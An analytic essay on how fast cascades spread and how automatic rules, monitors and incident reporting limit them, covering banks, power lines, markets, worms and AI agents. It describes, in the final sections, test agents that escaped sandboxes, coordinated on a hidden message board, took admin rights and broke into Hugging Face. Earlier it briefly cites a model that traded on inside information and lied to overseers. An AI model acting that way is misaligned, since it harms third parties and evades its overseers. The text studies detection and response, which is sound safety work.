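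After a shock, a bank can stay (keep its risky assets or even buy more from panicked sellers) or run (sell those assets and withdraw its lending). If the shock passes, the banks that stayed were right. If a crisis follows, the first bank to run gets the best prices and the last may go bankrupt. Each bank therefore tries to guess what the others will do, and if enough of them run, they cause the crisis they feared.

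A simplified calculation shows how little fear this takes. Suppose that running needlessly costs a bank $2 million, and that running in a real crisis saves it $18 million compared with staying. If the bank puts the probability of a crisis at q, running is the cheaper course when

q × 18 > (1 − q) × 2,

which means whenever q is above 10 per cent. A bank that is 85 per cent sure the shock will pass still runs.

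The game-theoretic model in Danielsson (2024) suggests that AI amplifies existing weaknesses in the financial system, such as heavy borrowing and shortages of cash. AI systems process information better and act faster than people, and they learn from common data. When one system acts, the others also have a reason to do the same. Danielsson and Uthemann add that most banks will have to buy their systems from a handful of vendors, which makes similar decisions more likely.

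When all the systems stay, they absorb the shock. AI would therefore make ordinary days calmer but the worst days worse. This is a problem for anyone who relies on statistical fragility warnings, because price variance could fall while the danger grew.

The range of minutes to hours is a judgement. Danielsson and Uthemann mention flash crashes in automated markets but no banking crisis that AI systems sped up. Contracts also limit speed, since a bank cannot call in a three-month loan within minutes, however fast its software is. The forecast is more plausible for assets that banks can sell at once and for funding that lenders can withdraw on demand.

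### Lending that starts by rule

Central banks normally decide case by case whether to lend in a crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann want them to commit beforehand to lending that starts automatically when market indicators reach set levels. Banks, and possibly other firms important to key markets, would receive cash or securities. They think requiring an official to approve each loan could make a crisis more likely, because the banks' AI systems would take the delay into account and join a run early. According to the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), some crisis facilities already start automatically, but most depend on human decisions and even committee meetings.

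In the simplified calculation, suppose that a loan lets a bank that stays avoid selling at panic prices. Running in a crisis then saves only $2 million instead of $18 million. The effect depends on how confident the bank is that the loan will come in time:

| Chance that the loan comes in time, as the bank sees it | Average saving from running in a crisis | The bank runs if it puts the probability of a crisis above |
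|---|---|---|
| 0 | $18 million | 10 per cent |
| 50 per cent | $10 million | 17 per cent |
| 90 per cent | $3.6 million | 36 per cent |
| 100 per cent | $2 million | 50 per cent |

Help that is only half certain hardly changes the bank's decision. Most of the benefit comes as help gets close to certain, which is the best argument for using a rule rather than an official's discretion.

The usual objection is that banks may take more risk if they expect a rescue, a problem known as moral hazard. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest setting the eligible collateral and the haircuts in advance. A haircut is the difference between the value of the collateral and the size of the loan. With a haircut of 20 per cent, a bank can borrow $80 million against bonds worth $100 million, so the central bank loses money only if the bank fails and the bonds lose more than a fifth of their value. This protects the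 central bank better than it restrains the borrower, who can still buy too many eligible bonds.

Central banks have traditionally kept their conditions for emergency help vague so that no bank can count on it, a practice known as constructive ambiguity. Daníelsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, argues that a published trigger can keep moral hazard low. If the central bank announces that it will step in once prices have fallen by a certain amount, AI systems have no reason to settle on strategies that make money only after a larger fall. He accepts that a badly designed trigger would invite gaming.

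For example, suppose a central bank starts lending when bond prices have fallen by 10 per cent, and they have fallen by 9. A fund expects to save $5 million by borrowing from it. The fund can push prices down the last point by selling $200 million of bonds at an average loss of half a per cent, which costs $1 million, so it expects to gain $4 million from the manipulation.

The central bank could use the average price over an hour, so the fund would have to hold prices down for longer. But a ten-minute run might then end before the average reached the trigger. A higher interest rate on the loans avoids that delay. If it cut the fund's saving to $500,000, the manipulation would no longer be profitable.

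A known lending trigger should at least have a weaker magnet effect than a circuit breaker's known limit, because a bank that expects a loan has a reason to wait.

### Asking the machines beforehand

Danielsson and Uthemann also propose direct links between the authorities' AI systems and those of the firms they supervise. A regulator could ask how each bank's system would respond to a given fall in prices, without collecting the bank's confidential data. By repeating the question with larger falls, it could look for the point at which many banks would sell together. Officials could treat that point as a fragility warning and set the lending trigger to act before prices fell that far. In a more ambitious version, the central bank's AI system would use the links during a crisis to test possible interventions, then carry out the best one, automatically or under human supervision.

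Their own evidence gives reason to distrust the answers. In one experiment they cite, researchers told a language model to obey securities law and maximise profits, but it traded on inside information and lied about it to its overseers. Daníelsson adds that the reactions of banks and authorities to severe stress stay hidden until the stress occurs, and that crises are too rare to provide much data. A system's answers in calm conditions are therefore weak evidence of what it will do in a crisis, although even a crude test might reveal that twenty banks had set the same selling limit.

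Daníelsson has similar doubts about kill switches. An exchange can suspend trading, but a bank that depends on AI to function cannot simply turn it off, and the shutdown might cause more disruption than the fault. Systems at several institutions also interact, and an AI system may anticipate an attempt to shut it down and adapt. For a kill switch to be usable, a bank therefore needs a fallback, such as a simpler program with fixed limits that staff have already tested.

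### Arming on dry days

Arming means using a fragility warning to lower trip thresholds, exposure or speed before any trigger arrives. Danielsson notes in the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a shock that is manageable on a calm day can become systemic during a liquidity crisis. A limit that suits a calm day may therefore be far too loose in a crisis.

A hypothetical power company has lines that run through a forest. Each day there is a 2 per cent chance that a branch touches a line. The forest is dry on 100 days a year, and on those days a contact has a 10 per cent chance of starting a fire that costs $500 million. On the other 265 days the chance is 0.1 per cent. A faster relay setting prevents 70 per cent of the fires but cuts off customers more often, which costs $300,000 a day.

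| When the fast setting is on | Expected fire losses per year | Cost of outages per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | $102.7 million | 0 | $102.7 million |
| Every day | $30.8 million | $109.5 million | $140.3 million |
| On the 100 dry days | $32.7 million | $30.0 million | $62.7 million |
| On 90 of the dry days and 30 others, by mistake | $39.4 million | $36.0 million | $75.4 million |

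Nobody in the example knows when a branch will fall, but arming the fast setting on dry days still cuts the total by 39 per cent, or by 27 per cent if the forecasters make the mistakes in the last row. The fast setting wastes money on wet days because there is too little fire risk for it to remove.

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a Californian utility, makes such decisions in advance for about 46,000 miles of line. According to Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026), the company decides once a day where the fire risk is high enough to turn on fast shutoff settings, which then stay on for 24 hours. If something strikes a line with these settings on, equipment cuts the power within a tenth of a second.

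PG&E (2021) reported 80 per cent fewer ignitions on lines with the fast settings than the average for the previous three years. PG&E's *Annual Implementation Report for 2025 Wildfire Mitigation Plan* (2026) reports a 69 per cent lower ignition rate in risky weather with these settings and a related detector of fallen lines. Filsinger Energy Partners use the same figure in the body of their report but 65 per cent in the summary. These are the company's own comparisons over time, and PG&E was also burying lines and cutting trees during those years. The settings probably prevented many fires, but the exact share they prevented is uncertain.

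Customers bear much of the burden. California's utility regulator, the CPUC, says the outages are frequent, come without notice and can last hours or days. In 2025 the average interruption on these lines lasted 137 minutes, and PG&E could not find a cause for about a third of them.

Disarming circuits promptly reduces this drawback. Before 2025, about a third of the inland circuits stayed armed for the whole peak season after the first warning. PG&E now arms and disarms them as conditions change. It has also tried giving repair crews updated weather information during the day. If rain has lowered the risk, they can restore power without first inspecting the line. Crews did this in 11 outages in 2025, restoring power within five minutes in two of them and after an average of 21 minutes in the other nine.

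In 2026, PG&E is testing an even faster setting on ten circuits for use on the most dangerous days. It shortens the time to clear a fault from nine cycles of the alternating current (0.15 seconds) to four (0.07 seconds) and reduces the fault's energy by up to 55 per cent. The 0.15 seconds is slightly longer than the tenth of a second that PG&E usually quotes. Because more customers may lose power with this setting, the company is adding sensors that help crews find faults and plans to have more staff on call.

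People can arm other systems by changing exposure or speed. The operator of the server with two retries could set software to turn off retries whenever the load passes 33 requests a second, raising the safe load to 100. A trading firm could lower its automatic spending limit from $20 million to $5 million when markets are fragile. The faulty program that buys $2 million of shares a second would then stop after 2.5 seconds instead of ten.

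In financial markets, arming can also start a cascade. If 100 funds respond to the same warning by halving their holdings that afternoon, their sales may trigger one. Daníelsson warns that fast private responses can synchronise when they rely on the same signals and thresholds. Limiting only new purchases is safer because it forces nobody to sell, but it leaves existing holdings as fragile as before.

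### Trading in batches

If a cascade would end before people could respond, they may be able to slow it down. An exchange pause stops trading only after prices have crossed a limit, whereas a batch auction limits the speed of trading all the time. Most exchanges match each order as soon as it arrives. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a fixed interval, then executes them together at a single price that balances supply and demand. An order gains no advantage from arriving a millisecond before another in the same batch.

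Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed this design in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, which they sent in draft to the US futures regulator and published in 2015. In their letter to the regulator, they argue that continuous markets implicitly assume infinitely fast computers. They expect batching to increase market depth, the volume that traders can buy or sell without moving the price far, and so make small flash crashes less likely.

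Batching also slows a chain of stop-loss orders, because a price set in one auction can trigger sales only in the next. In the earlier example, a 2-point fall set off sales that eventually lowered the price by 10 points. Ten rounds of selling would bring the fall to just over 9 points. If each round took 8 milliseconds, about the time that orders on Nasdaq took to respond to the futures price in 2010, the ten rounds would take 0.08 seconds. With five-second batches they would take 50 seconds, and stopping the chain after 15 seconds would limit the fall to about 6 points. An operator who needed five minutes would still be too late. If nobody intervened and no buyers arrived, the price would fall as far as it would without batching.

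Taiwan's stock exchange made the opposite change in March 2020, switching from batches of about five seconds to continuous trading, according to The TRADE. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, found that adverse selection rose substantially after the switch. Adverse selection is the loss traders suffer when they deal with somebody who has better or newer information. Other trading costs fell, which offset part of the increase. Volume rose, probably because fast traders were exploiting slightly out-of-date prices.

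Citadel Securities, a market maker with an interest in the outcome, studied the same change and found that continuous trading brought narrower gaps between buying and selling prices, more stable prices and better liquidity. The benefits of batching on ordinary days are therefore disputed, and trading costs on those days are weak evidence of how either design would perform in a crash.

### One new connection a second

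Williamson's *Throttling Viruses* proposes limiting the rate at which a computer can contact new machines. The proposal is based on the observation that a computer infected with a worm contacts as many different machines as it can, while a healthy one mostly returns to machines it has contacted recently. The limit should therefore hamper the worm, which depends on speed, much more than the user.

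Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, built a program that limits a computer's connections by rules set in advance. It lets the computer connect freely to the five machines it contacted most recently. Other connections wait in a queue, and once a second the program releases the one at the front. If 100 are waiting, it blocks all further connections. If the program mistakes normal activity for a virus, the user usually faces a short delay, because it holds back the first few connections without rejecting them.

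In the laboratory, the throttle stopped a computer infected with the Nimda worm after 0.25 seconds and one infected with Slammer after 0.02 seconds. Even without the final block, limiting Slammer to one probe a second instead of about 4,000 would have lengthened its doubling time from roughly ten seconds to 11 hours, giving people time to install the patch.

But a throttle protects other people's computers, so it has to be widespread. Even if throttles stopped three-quarters of the vulnerable computers from spreading Slammer at all, the worm would still double every 40 seconds through the rest. Twycross and Williamson saw a similar effect when they released Nimda on a network of 16 machines. Without throttles, the worm reached every machine in just over 20 minutes. With throttles on three-quarters of the machines, it reached about half of them in that time, and with throttles on all of them,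 it could not spread. Throttles on a quarter or half of the machines made little difference to the spread, but they did reduce the worm's traffic.

In 2003, researchers who tried the program on their own computers reported no loss of performance, and it mistook none of the recorded legitimate traffic for a worm. A modern web page may need to connect to dozens of servers, so the old limit would now be a nuisance, and someone has to keep revising it. A worm can also stay below the limit, but then it spreads slowly.

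### Compartments

Compartments limit how far a cascade can spread, as firebreaks do in a forest. Suppose a power grid has ten districts of equal size, and a cascade that starts in any of them blacks out all ten. If automatic switches confine the blackout to the district where it starts, the other nine keep their power. If the switches fail one time in ten and all ten districts lose power, the average loss is 1.9 districts per cascade, compared with ten without the switches.

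Separated districts can no longer share reserves. Suppose each district needs 100 MW on average, with independent fluctuations that have a standard deviation of 10 MW. If each keeps a reserve of three standard deviations, ten separate districts need 300 MW of reserve in total. A connected grid needs only about 95 MW for the same margin, because some districts use less than usual while others use more. An operator can avoid most of the extra reserve by keeping the districts connected on ordinary days and separating them automatically when a cascade begins, but then the switches have to open before the cascade crosses the boundary.

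The measured gain on PG&E's lines is smaller. Between 2023 and 2025, the company added 507 devices that divide its lines into shorter sections. The average number of customers affected by each fast-trip outage has fallen by 15 per cent over the past few years, which Filsinger Energy Partners attribute to this work. Sensitive settings are easier to justify when each trip cuts off fewer people.

### Who answers for the rule?

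In March 2022 the price of nickel rose extremely fast on the London Metal Exchange (LME), which had automatic price bands to limit sudden moves. According to the regulator's findings quoted by FOW (2025), only "relatively junior trading operations staff" were on duty in the early hours of 8 March. They did not alert senior managers, and they disabled the bands during the most extreme price moves.

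The British regulator, the FCA, fined the exchange £13.2 million, less 30 per cent for settling early. It found that disabling the bands had let the price rise much faster. Clifford Chance's *FCA LME Fine Highlights Disorderly Market Control Weaknesses* (2025) notes that the regulator did not decide whether the bands would have been enough if staff had left them on. The exchange later added a 15 per cent daily price limit.

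At the LME, night-shift staff could immediately suspend a rule that others had set in advance, so an institution needs to decide who may suspend a rule as carefully as who may set it. At PG&E, the rule worked as its designers intended, and customers still lost power. The company told its regulator in 2021 that it was taking accountability for the effect on their supply. Both organisations had to answer for the outcomes of the automatic systems they ran.

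Responsibility is harder to assign when an AI system makes the choice itself. The Systemic Risk Centre warns that it may be impossible to tell which of the bank, the vendor, an executive or the model's developers is responsible for a harmful decision, partly because such systems leave a limited audit trail. Punishing the wrong party could encourage firms to keep their systems opaque.

A fixed rule has the advantage that an investigator can check what the limit was, who approved it, what the sensor measured and whether anybody overrode the rule. If a central bank lent billions because of a false price reading, these checks would show whether the data supplier had sent a wrong price or officials had approved a rule that relied on a single source.

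## How fast do failures spread among AI agents, and how fast have people responded?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions, such as running code or searching the web, over many steps without a person approving each one. Companies often run hundreds or thousands of agents at once. If the agents can read one another's output, an error or a forbidden shortcut can spread from one to the rest. People can set limits on such a cascade in advance, but they need to know how fast it can grow to choose those limits well.

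### What sets the pace

An agent usually has to wait for its model to respond before each action. In *CASPIAN*, Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026) timed small teams of agents running on GPT-5.4. One turn of interaction averaged 12.8 seconds for ordinary tasks in one set of tests and 29.8 seconds during successful attacks in another. In 2010, orders on Nasdaq took 7 or 8 milliseconds to respond to the futures price, so the agents' turns were 1,600 to 4,300 times as long. If an operator needs five minutes to respond, a team of agents can take 10 to 23 turns in that time, while trading programs can react about 40,000 times.

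Running more agents in parallel increases the number of actions. If each step takes 20 seconds, 700 agents together take 35 steps a second. But an error spreads faster only if one agent's output reaches other agents and changes what they do. Suppose each affected agent passes the error to b others per step, on average. The number of affected agents is then multiplied by 1 + b at every step, until few unaffected ones remain:

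| Agents newly affected per step, for each affected agent (b) | Doubling time | Time from 1 to 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 0.1 | 2.4 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 0.01 | 23 minutes | 3.9 hours |

A shared channel, such as a common folder, raises b because a single post can reach every agent that looks there. The post also remains after the agent that wrote it has finished, so agents that start days later can read it. Trading programs also share a channel, but they exchange little besides the numbers in prices and orders, while agents can pass on plans, passwords and working tools.

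An agent can do damage faster than it takes steps, because it can write and start an ordinary program that runs without waiting for the model.

### Signals and responses, May to July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later published a technical report that gives the times of the main events in UTC, so we can compare when the signals appeared with when people responded.

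The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, isolated environments that were supposed to have no direct access to the internet. But the sandboxes shared an internal store of software packages, and agents had discovered they could leave messages for one another there.

The first such message dates from 12 May, when an agent in training asked for a missing file. On 26 May, agents used the store to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access. OpenAI describes no response to this.

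On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the store as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use made the store unavailable. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator rights over it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought a rebuilt version online early on 6 July with the known weaknesses fixed. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand the significance of the messages, although responders had seen the board in June.

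Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, and within 16 hours they had a new message board. On 10 July one of them posted 14 working Hugging Face credentials. Agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 on 11 July, and the intrusion continued until 13 July.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says only that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Hugging Face did not yet know who was responsible. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, adds that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. On 17 July OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked the company whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

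At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity inside its own network. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials they had found, and learned that it already had. Willison (2026) explains in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was when OpenAI realised both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI blocked the test completely that day and announced its role on 21 July.

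### Eleven days to notice, six hours to act

The table gives the time between each signal and 04:38 on 11 July, when Hugging Face first lost internal data. That interval is the most time anyone could have had to prevent the loss.

| Signal | Time before the first loss | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team notices messages and internet access, about 26 May | about 45 days | none described |
| Network alert, 27 June | about 2 weeks | staff investigate and let the run continue |
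| Administrator rights discovered, 5 July | 5 days | staff rebuild the store, tests restart |
| Agents regain internet access, 8 July | 3 days | none until 19 July |
| Agent posts Hugging Face credentials, 10 July | 19 hours | none until 19 July |
| Account alert, 19 July | 8 days too late | staff begin stopping the runs after 5.6 hours |

The detection delay, from the renewed internet access on 8 July to the alert on 19 July, was 11.5 days, or 98 per cent of the time before OpenAI began to stop the runs. In the remaining 5.6 hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of a server in OpenAI's own network. Even if staff had responded to the alert instantly, Hugging Face would have lost just as much.

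The agents worked too fast for people to follow. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports about 17,600 reconstructed actions in four and a half days. That is one every 22 seconds on average, and one every 11 seconds on 11 July, the busiest day.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' records at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them are on the staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files, roughly one every seven seconds. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack, averaging only 25 of the reconstructed actions each, so the pace came from the number of agents rather than the speed of any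 one.

More than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours of its first message. If "a few" means between three and six, the number of agents doubled every 30 to 60 minutes, about as fast as the Code Red worm spread. The comparison is loose, because agents found the board on their own while using the package store, and later growth depended on when OpenAI launched more of them. The attack fits the definition of a cascade better than the board's growth does, because each discovery an agent posted made it easier for others to join the attack. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part.

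OpenAI's difficulty was interpreting the early signals, more than responding quickly. Its staff could have stopped the tests at any time in the two weeks after the June alert, and even an alarm triggered exactly at onset on 8 July would have left them three days. Speed mattered more for Hugging Face, which had no access to the earlier signals. In under 13 hours, over a weekend, the agents went from running code on one part of its system to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day. It also used AI to analyse the attack records in hours instead of the usual days.

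The June alert looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But a cybersecurity test is meant to produce suspicious activity, and OpenAI doesn't say how many similar alerts proved harmless. Suppose that only one such alert in 100 precedes a break-in, and that pausing a test costs $50,000 and prevents a loss of $10 million. Under the flood economists' rule, pausing is still worthwhile, because the 1 per cent chance of a break-in is above the 0.5 per cent threshold.

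OpenAI has now adopted a rule along these lines. Monitoring software reads models' written reasoning and actions, and is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most serious alerts page somebody at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Staff let the June run continue because they saw no need to stop it, but the new rule would have required evidence that continuing was safe. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

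OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The two 30-minute steps and the 5.6 hours needed to begin stopping the runs add up to 6.6 hours, so the team could have begun stopping them before the breach. However, OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what to look for, and the people who received the June alert misjudged it.

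### Catching an error between agents

Venkatesh and colleagues timed the teams of agents for their work on CASPIAN, a system they built to detect a cascade while it is spreading. They draw on earlier studies, including *From Spark to Fire* (2026), that trace such cascades to three causes: agents amplify an error by reusing it, the way they are connected helps it spread, and a group that has agreed on it is slow to abandon it.

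After each turn, CASPIAN estimates how far one agent's activity helps to predict another's behaviour, beyond what the second agent's own past would predict. It does this separately for messages, shared memory, tools, and signs such as delays and errors. The combined estimates form a matrix with a row and a column for every agent. The program then calculates the matrix's two largest singular values, s₁ and s₂, which measure the strength of the two main patterns of influence. It starts to watch for a cascade when s₁ and the sum of the two values rise while the relative gap between them,

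1 − s₂/s₁,

shrinks. A burst of ordinary teamwork can raise the total influence, but the gap usually stays wide. In a cascade, the patterns of influence become coupled and reinforce each other.

If the change is abrupt and a path between agents is strong enough, CASPIAN raises the alarm in the same turn. Otherwise, it monitors for 1/gap turns before deciding. For example, s₁ = 4 and s₂ = 3 give a gap of 0.25, so it monitors for four turns.

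Researchers tested CASPIAN, a method for detecting cascades, by running 727 scenarios, 558 of which included an attack, on four systems for building teams of agents. On AutoGen, one of these systems, CASPIAN caught 79 per cent of cascades within five turns. The best rival method caught 52 per cent, and a language model that reviewed the last ten turns caught 44 per cent. On average, CASPIAN confirmed a cascade 1.5 to 2.7 turns after it began, depending on the system and the set of tests.

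At the measured pace, five turns last one to two and a half minutes, so the alarm would have to start an automatic pause.

Such a pause also needs a low false-alarm rate. At a threshold where 5 per cent of harmless runs caused an alarm, CASPIAN detected 79 per cent of attacks across all the tests. If one run in 100 contained a cascade, only about 14 per cent of alarms would be real. The 5 and 79 per cent figures are based on the strongest signal in each completed run, so live alarms may have a different false-alarm rate.

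CASPIAN might also have missed the message board in July. It ignores influence between agents unless their connection appears on a map of possible links. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents separate, so engineers would first have had to recognise the package store as a link. CASPIAN's tests also used small or moderate teams, not 1,200 agents.

*AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) looks for a single decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned a failure into a success. Its auditor, a fairly small language model, reads the record of a team's work after each step and either lets the work continue or raises an alarm, naming the faulty step and the agent responsible.

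They trained the model on part of a collection of about 2,300 recorded runs in mathematics, coding and research-style tasks. The first stage used pairs of records that were identical except that one had an extra step at the end, the decisive error. The correct answer was to continue for the shorter record and to raise an alarm for the longer one. In the second stage, they rewarded the model for naming the right agent and for coming close to the right step.

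| Auditor | Sound runs with a false alarm | Faulty runs with the right step named | Average distance from the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight | 2.4 per cent | 59.5 per cent | 0.59 steps |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading general model | 43.2 per cent | 54.0 per cent | 1.77 steps |

The last column measures how far the step an auditor blames is from the step where the error occurred, not how long the auditor took to detect the error. An auditor that raises the alarm at step 8 and correctly blames step 3 has a distance of zero, even though the error has had five steps to spread. The average leaves out failures the auditor missed. On a separate set of runs from other agent systems, AgentForesight's average distance was 1.62 steps, so it was less precise on unfamiliar work but still better than the models it was compared with.

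### A good predictor that did harm

An accurate warning can still make agents perform worse if the response disrupts work that was going well. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, February 2026) reports on a critic, a small model that reads an agent's work and predicts whether the task will fail. The critic's AUROC was 0.94, which means it gives a randomly chosen failing case a higher risk score than a randomly chosen succeeding case 94 per cent of the time.

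When the critic's estimated probability of failure exceeded 60 per cent, the researchers either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. They allowed at most three interventions per task.

On questions that require several facts, undoing an agent's actions cut its success rate from 64 to 38 per cent when it used the model MiniMax-M2.1. With the same critic and questions, an agent using GLM-4.7 stayed at 70 per cent. In simulated household tasks, where agents nearly always failed, a warning raised another agent's success rate from 5.8 to 8.6 per cent.

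We can derive the condition for a benefit by counting tasks. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without the critic. Of these failures, the interventions recover a share r. Of the tasks that would have succeeded, they disrupt a share d. The success rate therefore changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × d.

This is positive when p × r + p × d is larger than d, so intervention helps only if

p > d / (r + d).

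In a trial of 50 household tasks, r was 12 per cent and d was 56 per cent. The threshold was 0.56/0.68, or 82 per cent. The agent failed 89 per cent of the time, so the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 points, close to the 4.7 points the researchers measured when they undid actions.

The MiniMax agent failed on only 36 per cent of the questions. Vasudev and colleagues report that interventions disrupted 7.3 of its tasks for each one they recovered. If that ratio held for these questions, a 26-point loss in success rate would mean about 30 disrupted successes and 4 recovered failures per 100 tasks. Interventions would then help overall only if the agent failed on more than about 80 per cent of the questions, far above the actual 36 per cent.

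The researchers estimate that even a perfect predictor would raise success by only 4 to 8 points, because agents often cannot use a correction in the middle of a task. They recommend a trial of about 50 tasks before deploying a critic.

False alarms can raise d considerably. If every false alarm caused an otherwise successful run to fail, and alarms rescued 12 per cent of failing runs, intervention at AgentForesight's false-alarm rate of 2.4 per cent would help only when more than 17 per cent of runs would fail without it. At DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate of 43.2 per cent, that threshold would rise to 78 per cent.

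The condition treats a recovered failure and a disrupted success as equally important, which suits a quiz but not a break-in at another company. If preventing one failure is worth K successes, the threshold becomes

p > d / (K × r + d).

With the household trial's values of r and d, and K = 100, it falls from 82 to 4.5 per cent. Operators can therefore justify disrupting many harmless runs to prevent a serious intrusion, even when the same interventions would make an ordinary assistant worse. Pausing a run and saving its state may also disrupt the work less than trying to redirect the agent.

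### Seventy-two hours or fifteen days

Incident-reporting laws work on a slower timescale. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days.

For comparison, suppose that both deadlines had applied to the events of July 2026, counted from the day OpenAI recognised an incident:

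| Incident recognised | Report due after 72 hours | Report due after 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Agents hold administrator rights over the package store, 5 July | 8 July | 20 July |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, 20 July | 23 July | 4 August |

A report on 8 July would have come three days before Hugging Face lost any data, while one on 20 July would have come nine days after. The shorter deadline could have helped only if the law treated a break-in confined to the company's own network as a critical incident, which is uncertain. The regulator would also have had to understand the report and act on it within three days. For the incident recognised on 20 July, neither deadline could have limited the damage at Hugging Face.

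Developers can't meet a reporting deadline for an incident they haven't noticed. Between 8 and 19 July, OpenAI did not know that its agents had reached the internet again, so it had nothing new to report. An early report can also leave out the most important fact. On 8 July, OpenAI could have described the administrator rights but not the role of the message board, which its response leaders did not yet understand.

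Reports to a regulator can connect evidence that different companies hold. OpenAI says Hugging Face's investigation turned up the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that OpenAI's own responders had also found. The two companies recognised the connection within a day of exchanging these details. A regulator with reports from both could make such a match even if neither company knew whom to call. Reports can also warn other developers about a shared weakness, if the regulator passes the information on quickly.

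Over a longer period, incident reports could help to estimate the hazard rate. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Such a count can't be converted into a rate unless developers also report how many agents they ran and for how long.

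METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Such investigations take longer than either deadline allows. Wijk and colleagues published their findings on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI had identified its agents as the likely intruders. A brief first notice would therefore help people who may still be able to limit the damage, and a later explanation would help those who set the rules for the next test.
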